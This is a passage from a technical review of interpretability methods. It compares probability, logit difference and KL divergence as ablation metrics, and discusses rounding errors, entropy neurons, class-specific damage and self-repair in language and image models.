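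When the probability of the correct answer starts near zero, it also hides components that lower that answer. On the IOI task with the second "John" replaced, patching measured by probability failed to detect one of the two negative name movers, head 11.10 (head 10 in layer 11, counting from zero). The correct name had an average probability of 0.03 in the corrupted run, so no patch could lower that average by more than 0.03. The two-standard-deviation threshold for detecting a negative effect was −0.027, which a patch could reach only by pushing the probability almost to zero. Head 11.10 scored −0.022, short of the threshold.

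When Zhang and Nanda used Gaussian noise, the correct name had a probability of 0.13, which could fall far enough for measuring probability to reveal both negative heads. When they instead replaced all the names with three unrelated ones, the correct name's probability started at 0.0005, and measuring probability revealed neither head. Logit difference still worked because logits have no lower bound.

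They ran similar comparisons on two more tasks. In the greater-than task, GPT-2 small reads a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1745 to 17" and should continue with a number above 45. In the docstring task, a small four-layer model fills in the name of a function's argument in the documentation of Python code. The table gives the number of heads that each metric detected under token replacement. For the docstring task, it counts each head separately at each token position.

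| What was detected | Probability | Logit difference | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, second "John" changed: negative name movers (of 2) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| IOI, first two names changed: name movers (of 3) | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| IOI, first two names changed: negative name movers (of 2) | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Greater-than: all heads | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Docstring: all heads, by position | 2 | 7 | 3 |

The strongest components usually appear under every metric. The three greater-than heads identified using probability also appear under the other two metrics, and all three metrics identify the two docstring heads that an earlier study had found to move the argument's name directly. The metrics differ on weaker and negative components. A metric that identifies more heads isn't necessarily better, since some of the extra heads may not belong to the mechanism. The threshold also depends on the spread of the effects, so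 a few very large scores under one metric make it harder for other heads to reach it.

Dividing by a probability can exaggerate differences even more. Stolfo and colleagues measured the effect of patching on arithmetic in GPT-J partly by the relative change in the correct answer's probability, (P_patched − P_corrupted) / P_corrupted. Zhang and Nanda reproduced the very pronounced peaks this metric gives under token replacement and traced them to the denominator, which is usually tiny. A patch that raises the probability from 0.001 to 0.01 scores 9, although the model still almost never gives the correct answer.

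### The case for logit difference

Heimersheim and Nanda argue that logits are the natural unit for a transformer, because its components add their outputs to the residual stream. If a head always lowers the logit of a repeated name by 1, it adds 1 to the logit difference whatever the other components do, but its effect on probability depends on how confident the model already is. The effects of components on the logits don't add up exactly, because the model rescales the stream just before computing the logits and some components' outputs depend on earlier ones' outputs. But they add up closely enough that researchers can often split a logit difference into contributions from individual components.

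Accuracy is especially poor at measuring partial contributions. Suppose "Mary" leads by 3.5 logits and four heads each contribute 1 logit to that lead. Ablating any one head leaves accuracy unchanged, so none seems to matter. If a researcher ablates them one after another, accuracy changes only at the fourth, when the lead falls from 0.5 to −0.5. The fourth head then seems solely responsible, although it contributes no more than the others. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend continuous metrics for finding components and reserve accuracy for confirming a finished explanation, when it may only matter whether the model gets the answer right.

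Log probability avoids the worst distortion that probability introduces, but it levels off once the answer is nearly certain. In ablation C, the correct logit rises by 2 and the log probability by only 0.06. Log probability also does not distinguish a component that raises the logit of "Mary" relative to "John" from one that raises the logits of names in general.

In denoising experiments, where the corrupted model starts out confident in the wrong answer, the logit difference can improve even if a patch only breaks the model. Suppose that "Paris" and "Rome" have logits of 4 and 1 in the clean run, and 1 and 4 in the corrupted run. The logit difference goes from 3 to −3. If a patch breaks the model so that both cities get a logit of 0, the logit difference rises to 0, and the normalised score is (0 + 3) / (3 + 3) = 0.5. The patch appears to have restored half of the behaviour, but it has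 only removed the model's preference for "Rome". Heimersheim and Nanda advise looking at the two answers' logits or log probabilities separately to catch such cases. In this example, the logit of "Paris" falls from 1 to 0.

### The case for KL divergence

The logit difference requires a correct answer and a wrong one. KL requires neither, so researchers can use it on any next-token prediction. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) introduced ACDC, an algorithm that searches for a circuit by keeping the KL divergence between the circuit and the full model low. The paper describes low KL as the simplest and most robust target across its tasks. On IOI, the search recovered only heads from the known circuit. The docstring task was the exception, which fits Zhang and Nanda's results. They found three heads at the position of the argument's name using logit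 difference, but detected none of them using KL.

KL also penalises a circuit for outperforming the full model. A circuit with half of the helpful heads and none of the negative ones can match or exceed the full model's logit difference while computing something different. Its output distribution would probably still differ from the full model's, which would increase the KL. *Circuit Condensation* measures KL alongside accuracy because a circuit can choose the right answer without reproducing the rest of the full model's output. But KL does not always reveal negative components. It missed both negative name movers when Zhang and Nanda corrupted the first two names, as the table of detections shows.

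Because KL divergence covers the whole output, it also responds to changes unrelated to the task. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend it mainly for comparing full outputs, rather than for studying one specific choice.

In patching experiments, plain KL has a further problem, because it measures distance from only one of the two runs. A patch can move the output away from both the clean and the corrupted distributions and still get a high score. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) guards against this with a directional version,

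KL(P_corrupted ‖ P_patched) − KL(P_clean ‖ P_patched)

which is high only if the patched output lies closer to the clean distribution than to the corrupted one.

KL doesn't cover the whole output evenly, either. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) gives the approximation for small changes. If an intervention changes each logit by δᵢ, then

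KL ≈ ½ Σᵢ pᵢ (δᵢ − δ̄)²

where δ̄ = Σᵢ pᵢδᵢ is the average change. In words, KL is half the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its original probability. Take a model that splits its prediction evenly between "cup" and "glass". Raising one logit by 0.2 and lowering the other by 0.2 gives a KL of 0.02. The same change to two tokens with probabilities of 0.0001 each gives 0.000004, which is 5,000 times smaller, although the logits have moved just as far.

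A low KL therefore doesn't show that an ablation left the model's internal state intact. A model's internal representations can change greatly with only a negligible rise in KL when the output changes are confined to tokens of near-zero probability (*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, 2026). This may not matter for predicting what the model will output on the same prompts, but it matters more for determining whether two models compute the answer in the same way.

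### Rounding errors in small KL scores

Very small KL values can also be wrong because computers round numbers. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in PyTorch, the library that most interpretability researchers use. True KL can't be negative, but users have reported negative values since 2019. The usual advice is to set these to zero, which hides the wrong sign but doesn't correct the inaccurate positive values.

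Very small KL divergences are hard to compute accurately because of cancellation. If two distributions differ by a small relative amount d, their KL is roughly of size d². The standard formulas compute it by adding much larger positive and negative terms, each with a rounding error. The relative rounding error is about 0.00000006 in FP32, the usual 32-bit number format, and about 0.0005 in the 16-bit format FP16. Once the true KL is as small as the rounding error, the computed value is mostly noise.

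This affects circuit searches because they often score each connection by the KL divergence between the intact output and the output with that connection ablated. Most connections have little effect on the output, so most scores are tiny. Yang and colleagues recomputed the scores accurately and counted an ordinary score as wrong if it was negative or differed from the accurate one by more than 10%. They also checked how many of the true top 1,000 connections the ordinary scores recovered.

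| Task and model | Format | Wrong scores | Top 1,000 recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | FP32 | 19% | 100% |
| Greater-than, GPT-2 small | FP32 | 46% | 100% |
| IOI, GPT-2 medium | FP32 | 59% | 100% |
| IOI, GPT-2 small | FP16 | 81% | 96% |
| Greater-than, GPT-2 small | FP16 | 7% | 70% |
| IOI, GPT-2 medium | FP16 | 81% | 38% |

In FP32, the errors fall mainly on scores below about 0.000001. They affected the larger GPT-2 model more than the smaller one because its scores were smaller, with a median of 0.00000003 compared with 0.0000009. The errors can change which minor connections pass a threshold, but they leave the most important ones in place, so a published circuit made of the strongest connections is probably safe from this problem. A search in FP16 isn't safe, and the share of wrong scores can understate the damage. On the greater-than task, 7% of the FP16 scores were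 wrong, but 30% of the top 1,000 connections dropped out.

Carrying out only the final KL calculation in a more precise format doesn't solve the problem, because the model's rounded probabilities already contain errors. Yang and colleagues instead start from the logits. With uᵢ = log(pᵢ/qᵢ), computed from differences between the two sets of logits, they rewrite the formula as

KL = Σᵢ qᵢ (uᵢ exp(uᵢ) − exp(uᵢ) + 1)

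No term in this sum is negative, so large terms no longer have to cancel. The method also computes each term accurately when uᵢ is close to zero. With it, no FP32 scores in the table were wrong, and in FP16 the top 1,000 for GPT-2 medium was 99.9% correct.

Rounding causes a different failure when a probability is so small that the computer stores it as zero. If the altered model gives zero probability to a token that has nonzero probability in the intact model, the KL is infinite. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports infinite KL values with Pythia-160M even in FP64, a 64-bit format, so its main results include only differences in logits and probabilities.

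### When the metrics agree

Several comparisons found that the choice of metric made little difference. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* reached qualitatively the same conclusions with KL, where it could be used, as with the other two metrics. *What Drives Representation Steering?* used both logit difference and its own directional KL to search for the circuits through which an added vector changes whether a model refuses a request. The results differed only marginally, so the paper kept logit difference as its main metric.

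Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, found that two seemingly different metrics, one internal and one based on the model's output, agreed closely. Their method copies the weights of one component from an instruction-tuned model into the base model it was trained from, and tests whether the base model then behaves more like the tuned one. The main metric, which is internal, measures how closely the patched model's residual stream aligns with the average difference in the stream between prompts with and without a given instruction. They then repeated the search using the KL divergence from the tuned model's output. On Llama-3.1-8B, with an instruction to write in capital letters, the two metrics produced nearly identical maps of important components, and the top 20 heads and top 200 neurons largely overlapped.

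This is good evidence that an internal metric can replace an output metric, but it comes from one task in one model. Both metrics also measure movement towards the same tuned model, so they are more likely to agree than two metrics with different targets. *Understanding Layer Patching in Model Size Interpolation* (2026) used several metrics to choose which layers to exchange between a small model and a large one. An internal metric, the similarity of last-layer activations, gave significantly worse results than KL or perplexity. KL and perplexity performed similarly on classification tasks, probably because a strong model's predictions are close to the real text, but KL was more consistent when the models generated text.

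The definitions suggest when to expect agreement. If only two tokens have any real chance, the correct token's probability is

pᵣ = 1 / (1 + exp(−LD))

and on any one prompt, probability, log probability and logit difference must rise and fall together. They can still rank components differently after averaging over many prompts, since the same change in logits has a larger effect on probability for some prompts than for others. Once other tokens gain or lose probability, as "the" does in ablation B, the metrics can disagree even on a single prompt.

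Heimersheim and Nanda recommend calculating many metrics for every patch, since each takes very little compute compared with running the model. Agreement among all the metrics is stronger evidence than any one of them alone. When the metrics disagree, Heimersheim and Nanda trust logit difference the most, though in the three-token example that would mean concluding that ablation B had no effect.

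## Why can an ablation matter when the task score does not move?

If an ablation leaves the task score unchanged, the component may do nothing for the task. But the score can also stay the same because the damage is too small to change the top-ranked answer, affects too few cases to move the average much, or changes something the score doesn't measure, such as the model's confidence. Later components can also reduce the damage by compensating for the loss, as the backup name movers do in the IOI circuit.

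### Damage below the threshold

Accuracy on a prompt has a threshold, because it changes only when the correct token loses its lead over its strongest rival. If that lead is m logits and an ablation lowers every lead by δ, accuracy falls by the share of prompts on which

0 < m ≤ δ

Suppose the leads on five prompts are 0.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Lowering all of them by 0.4 changes no answers, and lowering them by 1 changes only one. A model with large leads can therefore lose much of them before its accuracy falls.

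Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, reports two such cases from a comparison of three language models. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B have about a billion parameters each. OLMoE 1B-7B has 7 billion but uses only about 1 billion of them for any one token. For the IOI task, Xu picked out heads by where they attend at the end of the sentence. Name mover candidates attend mostly to the correct name, and S-inhibition candidates to the repeated one. Xu then applied mean ablation to the top five heads of each type. As a control, Xu also ablated ten random sets of five other heads from the same layers. These are the results for OLMoE:

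| Heads ablated | Change in top-1 accuracy (points) | Change with random heads (mean ± standard deviation) | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 3.95 |
| Name movers | −18 | −0.5 ± 5.1 | not reported |
| S-inhibition | +0.6 | −10.6 ± 13.5 | 0.95 |

The S-inhibition heads look useless when measured by accuracy, and random heads from the same layers look more important. But removing the S-inhibition heads cuts the model's preference for the correct name, measured by logit difference, by three quarters. Xu concludes that in OLMoE the name movers determine which token the model predicts, while the S-inhibition heads determine how strongly the model prefers it.

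The evidence for that division of labour is incomplete. Xu asserts that the S-inhibition heads affect logit difference more than random heads do, but gives no figure for the random heads. The accuracy losses vary so widely across the random sets that some evidently contained important heads, and ablating those sets may have lowered the logit difference too. Xu also gives no logit difference for the name movers, so it is unclear whether they affect logit difference less than the S-inhibition heads do.

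The threshold may not be the only reason accuracy held steady. Before any ablation, OLMoE gave the correct name a higher logit than the repeated one on 99.6% of prompts, but its top-1 accuracy was only 58.6%. On about 41% of prompts, some other token, such as a function word or a punctuation mark, had a higher logit than both names. Accuracy therefore often depends on whether the correct name outscores a word like "the", whereas the logit difference compares only the two names. If the ablation had lowered the correct name's logit by much, such words would probably have outscored it on more prompts. Since they didn't, most of the drop in the logit difference probably came from a rise in the repeated name's logit, as one would expect after removing heads that suppress it.

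An average logit difference also doesn't show how many prompts have crossed the threshold. When Xu ablated both types of head together in Pythia 1B, the average fell from 4.00 to −0.47, but the correct name still came first on 37.6% of prompts.

Xu's other case comes from the greater-than task, where all three models score 99.6%. The logit difference here is the average logit of the two-digit numbers above the start year's last two digits minus the average logit of those below. Xu ablated the five heads that attend most selectively to those digits of the start year. In OLMo, the logit difference fell by 1.98 from about 5.0, while accuracy fell by only 0.6 points. In OLMoE, the logit difference fell by 2.33 from about 4.8, and accuracy fell by 4.6 points. Ablating OLMoE's eight previous-token heads instead reduced the logit difference slightly less (by 2.21) but accuracy more (by 6.0 points),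 so which group matters more depends on the metric. Ablating random heads had almost no effect on accuracy in any of the models.

Xu calls top-1 accuracy the wrong primary metric for ablation studies in these models and recommends reporting logit difference alongside it. Reporting both is sensible, but ablation changed the logit difference without changing accuracy in only two of Xu's 12 combinations of task and model, and each model was trained only once.

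One of Xu's baselines also conflicts with earlier work. Xu reports that GPT-2 small can't do the IOI task, because it ranks the correct name above the repeated one on only 57% of prompts and has a top-1 accuracy of 13%. Wang and colleagues found that it ranks the correct name higher on 99.3% of prompts. Xu doesn't explain the discrepancy. It may arise because Xu chose words that are single tokens for Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE but didn't check this for GPT-2, which splits text differently. Wang and colleagues' figure is more credible, because it comes from far more sentences and the model's later results on IOI would make little sense if it were close to guessing. The conflict doesn't directly affect the OLMoE results, but it undermines Xu's claim that models become able to do the task only at around a billion parameters.

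### Damage diluted by an average

The best-known dispute about averages concerns image classifiers. Researchers had long studied single units by looking for the images that activate them most, and had found units that respond to dog heads, bicycle wheels and other recognisable things. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, questioned whether such units matter. They measured each unit's class selectivity,

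(a − b) / (a + b)

where a is the unit's average activation on images of its preferred class and b is its average on all other classes. A score of 1 means that the unit responds to one class only, and 0 means that it responds equally to all of them. When they ablated units, selectivity was a poor guide to how much overall accuracy fell. They concluded that studying highly selective units could be a misleading way to understand a network.

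Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the experiment but also measured accuracy on each class. One of their networks was AlexNet, an early image classifier, trained to recognise 365 kinds of place. One unit in its last convolutional layer responds to beds. Setting that unit's weights and bias to zero lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms.

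A large fall in accuracy on one class barely changes the overall score because each class has only 200 of the 73,000 test images. A fall of 23 points on youth hostels is 46 more mistakes, which lowers the overall score by 0.06 points. Youth hostels and bedrooms together account for about half of the 0.2-point overall drop.

Many other units behaved like the bed unit. No single ablation in the layers tested lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point, but for more than half the units in the last convolutional layer, ablation lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points and also reduced it on fountains and hot springs. Removing more selective units tended to reduce overall accuracy less, as Morcos and colleagues had found, but to reduce accuracy on the worst-affected class more.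 The two groups' measurements are therefore compatible, but Zhou and colleagues rejected the inference that selective units are unimportant.

The worst of 365 class results could look bad even for a unit that does nothing in particular, so Zhou and colleagues also ablated random directions in the layer's activations, each a mixture of many units, and recorded the worst-affected class. Ablating real units did more class-specific damage than ablating random directions. They also used the units' response patterns to predict which class each ablation would harm most. On networks not used to fit the predictor, it was right about 39% of the time, far above chance for 365 classes.

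These results describe what a particular trained network relies on, and training can change that. When Zhou and colleagues trained AlexNet with dropout, which randomly switched off half the units in the last convolutional layer at each training step, ablating any one unit did much less damage to any one class, though the network's accuracy was 2% lower. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, later trained networks with a penalty on selectivity. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, they cut selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without losing accuracy and almost eliminated it with a loss of about 2%. On another image set, reducing selectivity raised accuracy by over 2%. A network evidently doesn't need highly selective units to classify well, but one that has learned to recognise bedrooms through a bed unit will still do worse on bedrooms without it.

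A change in one class affects the average more when there are fewer classes. In the digit classifier that Meyes and colleagues studied, a 23-point fall on one of the ten digits would lower overall accuracy by about 2.3 points. The average can still hide the classes that an ablation spares. The most damaging ablation, of unit 12, lowered overall accuracy by 44.5 points. Accuracy fell by more than 80 points on each of the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9, but by less than 10 points on each of four others.

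Gains can also offset losses within an average. Removing unit 3, for example, improved accuracy on fives, and Meyes and colleagues found gains on some digit after other ablations too. They suggest that training lowers accuracy on a few digits while getting many more right. But accuracy on fives is measured only on images of fives, so it would also rise if the damaged network labelled images "5" more often, whatever digit they showed. Counting the other digits labelled "5" would show whether removing the unit made the network better at recognising fives or only more likely to use that label.

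### Functions that the score does not test

Some components mainly affect how confident a model is in its answer, which top-1 accuracy doesn't measure. A common proxy for confidence is the entropy of the model's prediction,

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

which is zero when one token has all the probability and rises as the probability spreads out. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, examined "entropy neurons", a small group of neurons in a model's last MLP block that change the entropy while rarely changing the top answer.

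Entropy neurons act through a step called LayerNorm. Just before a model computes its logits, LayerNorm subtracts the average of the numbers in the residual stream and divides the result by their standard deviation. An entropy neuron adds a large vector to the stream in directions that the final matrix maps to nearly zero, so the vector contributes almost nothing to the logits directly. But it increases the standard deviation, so LayerNorm divides everything else in the stream by a larger number, and the differences between logits all shrink by about the same factor.

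In the three-token example, the logits are 4 for "Mary", 1 for "John" and 0 for "the". If an entropy neuron halves them to 2, 0.5 and 0, the probability of "Mary" falls from 94% to 74% and the entropy rises from 0.27 to 0.75 nats, but the order stays the same. Pure rescaling never changes which token comes first, however small the lead. Damage below a threshold, by contrast, would cause wrong answers on harder prompts, where the leads are smaller.

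To test this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues fixed each neuron at its average activation and measured the change in loss, both with LayerNorm's divisor free to change and with it held at its original value. Holding the divisor fixed made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. For entropy neurons, it removed about 80% of the effect in GPT-2 small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30% to 40% in the Pythia and Gemma models, so the explanation is less complete for those models.

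One of these neurons in GPT-2 small is especially active when text repeats itself. Stolfo and colleagues gave the model passages of 100 tokens followed by an exact copy. The model normally becomes much more confident during the copy, because it can predict each token from the first occurrence. When they capped the neuron's activation at its average from the first occurrence, the entropy of the model's predictions fell by up to a further 70%. On natural text with repeated six-token phrases, the reduction was up to 20%.

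The neuron seems to act as a hedge against confident errors. Limiting its activation slightly reduces the loss on tokens the model predicts correctly, but increases it on tokens where the model is confident and wrong. For example, when the model wrongly predicts "otherapy" after "Mes", the neuron's activity limits the loss. These opposite effects partly cancel in the average loss, so even a metric that responds to confidence can understate the neuron's effect. Measuring the loss separately on tokens the model gets right and tokens it gets wrong shows both effects.

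In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) disabled the mechanism another way, by fine-tuning GPT-2 models while replacing LayerNorm's variable divisor with a constant, one layer at a time. In the resulting version of GPT-2 medium, ablating the three strongest entropy neurons no longer affected the loss. The change did almost no harm as measured by the model's loss on held-out web text, which was 2.76, compared with 2.81 for the original and 2.74 for a copy fine-tuned with LayerNorm intact.

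The model had nevertheless become overconfident. Its average entropy fell from 2.86 in the original to 2.53. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between the probability it gives its predictions and how often they are right, rose from about 0.019 to 0.034. (The paper prints the first figure as 0.0019, but its confidence interval of 0.018 to 0.020 suggests a misprint.) The entropy neurons may not account for the whole change. Baroni and colleagues suspect that removing LayerNorm affected confidence in other ways, and ordinary fine-tuning alone had weakened the neurons' effect.

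Entropy neurons also don't obviously explain why chat models differ in confidence from their base models. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same entropy neurons, with very similar weights, before and after post-training, and concluded that they can't account for the difference. But it compared the neurons' weights, not their activity, and a neuron with unchanged weights can still have a different effect if earlier layers activate it more or less often.

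### When a secondary effect is important

With enough prompts and metrics, almost any ablation will produce some measurable change, so its effect must first be compared with that of ablating random components on the same metric. Even an effect larger than the random ones may be small. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) ablated 12 entropy neurons in Phi-1.5, a model with about a billion parameters, and compared the results with ablations of 100 random sets of the same size. The prompts contradicted what the model had learned, as in "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of".

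Ablating the entropy neurons changed the source of the model's answer, from its own knowledge to the prompt or the reverse, more often than ablating about 99% of the random sets did, but very few answers changed. When the model had originally given its own learned answer, it switched to the prompt's false one in 0.4% of cases, compared with 0.2% for random neurons. When it had originally given neither answer, it switched to the prompt's in 2.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% for random neurons. In Llama-3-8B, ablating the entropy neurons caused this second kind of switch in 6.2% of cases. This is good evidence that the neurons slightly restrain copying and change a few top answers, but they explain little of how these models choose between what they have learned and what they have just read.

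Whether a larger effect matters depends on how people use the output. If a program always takes OLMoE's most likely next token, losing the S-inhibition heads makes little difference on Xu's prompts. But many programs sample the next token in proportion to its probability. A logit difference of 3.95 gives the correct name odds of about 52 to 1 over the repeated one, while a difference of 0.95 gives it odds of only about 2.6 to 1, so a model with the smaller difference would often produce the wrong name. Similarly, losing the bed unit is trivial for someone sorting photographs of all 365 kinds of place, but serious for someone sorting photographs of hotels.

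Confidence matters when people use it to decide which answers to trust. For example, systems that answer questions from retrieved documents sometimes treat high entropy as a warning that the model has made something up. In *INTRYGUE*, Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) found that ablating 30 entropy neurons consistently lowered the entropy of generated answers, while ablating 50 random neurons in the same layer had almost no effect. They also found that induction heads, which help the model copy correct answers from the documents, make the entropy neurons more active. A faithful answer can therefore have high entropy and trigger a false alarm.

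To fix this, they scale the entropy down when the induction heads are active. They measured how well the adjusted score separates invented answers from faithful ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For Llama-2-7B, the adjustment raised the result from 0.65 to 0.72 on question answering, but left it at 0.60 on summaries of news articles.

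## Do other components hide the effect of an ablation?

Other components often hide part of an ablation's effect. Suppose an attention head adds 2 logits to the correct answer. After a researcher ablates it, later components receive a different input from the residual stream, and their contributions rise by 1.5 logits in total, so the answer's logit falls by only 0.5. The head's direct effect is 2 logits, but its total effect is 0.5. Ranking heads by total effect would place it below a head that adds 0.6 logits and whose loss no other component compensates for.

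Measuring the later components before and after the ablation reveals where the other 1.5 logits went. In this made-up model, they come from two places:

| Component | Contribution, intact | Contribution, head ablated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablated head | 2.0 | 0 | −2.0 |
| Later attention head | 0.3 | 1.3 | +1.0 |
| Later neuron | −0.8 | −0.3 | +0.5 |
| Everything else | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Final logit | 4.0 | 3.5 | −0.5 |

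After the ablation, the later head produces some of the effect that the ablated head used to have. The neuron was already lowering the answer's logit before the ablation, and now lowers it less.

To calculate these contributions, researchers multiply a component's output by the part of the final matrix that produces the answer's logit, and keep LayerNorm's divisor at its value in the intact run. This method, direct logit attribution, misses components that work only through others. In the IOI circuit, the S-inhibition heads affect the answer mainly by influencing the name movers, so this method would make them look unimportant.

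### From backup heads to the Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues discovered this kind of compensation while checking that they had found every name mover in GPT-2 small. They ablated all three at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then repeated their path patching in the ablated model to see which heads now affected the logits directly, and called the eight strongest "backup name movers".

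These eight heads behave quite differently from one another in the intact model. Four act much like name movers, two copy both names equally, one mainly copies the first "John", and one seems to copy the subjects of clauses. Wang and colleagues guessed that GPT-2 developed backups because it was trained with dropout, which removes random parts of a network's activity during training, so the network has to learn to work without them.

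McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla trained without dropout. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of each attention layer and MLP block in turn with outputs from 15 other prompts, and measured the change in the logit of the token that the intact model ranked first.

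McGrath et al. (2023) expected the total effect of an ablation to be at least as large as the direct effect, because removing a layer should also disrupt the layers that depend on it. The total effect was smaller in most layers and on most prompts. When they ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed more than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads when it loses one.

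Late MLP blocks also compensated. They tend to lower the leading token's logit in the intact model, and they lowered it less after an ablation. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The size of the compensation followed the size of the loss most closely at layer 23 of 32, where it explained 92% of the variance. Almost all of the response at that layer came from MLP blocks.

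Dropout therefore isn't necessary for compensation, though it may still contribute in GPT-2. McGrath and colleagues suggest that training itself might occasionally break components, which would favour networks that still work without them. They call this conjecture and did not test it.

### Self-repair on ordinary text

IOI sentences and factual prompts are narrow tests, and ablating a whole layer is a drastic intervention. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads on ordinary text instead. They defined self-repair as

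self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit and ΔDE is the change in the ablated head's direct effect. In the opening example, this is −0.5 − (−2) = 1.5 logits.

Rushing and Nanda ran Pythia-1B on 1 million tokens from its training data and replaced each attention head's output with its output on unrelated text. For many heads, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. When they looked at the 2% of tokens on which each head had the largest direct effect, this pattern held across model sizes and families, especially in later layers.

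The repair was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. When a single head in Pythia-410M was ablated, later components restored almost nothing on some tokens. On others they restored more than the head had contributed, so ablating it improved the prediction. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single mechanism or follow simple rules.

They are less worried about how this affects finding circuits. A few heads usually matter far more than the rest, so they stay near the top even when their measured effects shrink by a large proportion. The risk is greater for heads of moderate importance, since a search could include one and miss another only because later components compensate more for the second.

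### Rescaling and anti-erasure

Some self-repair comes from LayerNorm, the same step through which entropy neurons act. Let S be its divisor in the intact run and S′ its divisor after an ablation. If no other component responds, the correct token's logit changes by

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

Removing a head often shrinks the residual stream, because the head's output tends to point in the same direction as the rest of the stream. The divisor then shrinks too, which enlarges every remaining contribution. Suppose the correct logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.3 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, and a 2% change in the divisor hides more than half of the head's contribution.

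Pythia models allow a clean test of whether LayerNorm hides the effect of an ablation, because each layer's attention heads and MLP block run in parallel, so only LayerNorm comes after the heads in the last layer. Rushing and Nanda ablated one such head in Pythia-160M and looked at the tokens where its direct effect was largest. LayerNorm's divisor shrank on 91% of these tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. For another head in that layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the logit of a correct token that the head had been supporting.

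They estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across models. They rightly treat this as a rough indication. Before averaging, they limited the share for each token to between 0% and 100%, so cases where rescaling made the damage worse counted as zero.

Their other partial cause is anti-erasure. Erasure occurs when a later component partly cancels an earlier one, and anti-erasure is the loss of that cancellation when the earlier component is ablated. Suppose a head adds 2 logits and a later neuron responds to the head's output by subtracting 1.4, leaving a net 0.6. Ablating the head also stops the neuron's subtraction, so the output falls by 0.6 instead of 2, and the self-repair is 1.4.

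A few neurons often account for much of this effect. In Llama-7B, Rushing and Nanda ablated one late head and measured all 11,008 neurons in the final MLP block. In over 40% of cases, the neuron with the largest response made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect. But these neurons differ between prompts. When they ablated a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten with the largest responses on more than 16% of the tokens they examined.

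Picking out the strongest neurons also exaggerates their share of the repair. Rushing and Nanda suspect that about 40% of the neurons in the final block change slightly after an ablation, and that these changes mostly cancel out. The largest positive changes can therefore add up to more than the block's total contribution to self-repair.

### Accounting for the whole gap

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, divided the gap between direct and total effects into parts that add up almost exactly. They used the IOI task and ablated "retrieval heads", which attend to the correct name and raise its logit, much as name movers do. They measured separately the "copy-suppression heads", which attend to the name that the model is about to predict and lower its logit. Their equation is

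H = D − R − B − N

H is the fall in the logit difference, and D is the direct contribution that the ablated heads lost. R is the amount by which copy suppression weakened, B is the net change in all other heads and MLP blocks, and N is the effect of the final normalisation. In GPT-2 XL, ablating the ten strongest retrieval heads led to 0.97 logits of repair. The other heads and MLP blocks supplied 0.51 logits of this, weaker copy suppression supplied 0.32, and normalisation supplied the rest.

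Compensation can also hide damage from quantisation, which stores a model's weights at lower precision to save memory. When Gupta and colleagues reduced the weights of ten retrieval heads in Pythia-410M to 4 bits, those heads lost 1.70 logits of direct contribution, but the output fell by only 0.54. They deliberately used a crude rounding method, so the numbers don't predict how a well-made quantised model would behave.

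To see how much damage the later heads were hiding, they ablated retrieval heads and fixed the outputs of responding heads at their values from the intact model. The table gives the results for three Pythia models, in logits. A negative fall means the logit difference rose.

| Model | Direct contribution lost | Fall with normal responses | Fall with backup heads fixed | Fall with backup and suppression heads fixed |
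|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

In the smallest model, the ablated heads would seem slightly harmful if we measured only the output. Holding the later heads fixed shows that they were hiding nearly all of the damage. In the 12B model, more than two thirds of the lost contribution shows up in the output even when the later heads are not held fixed.

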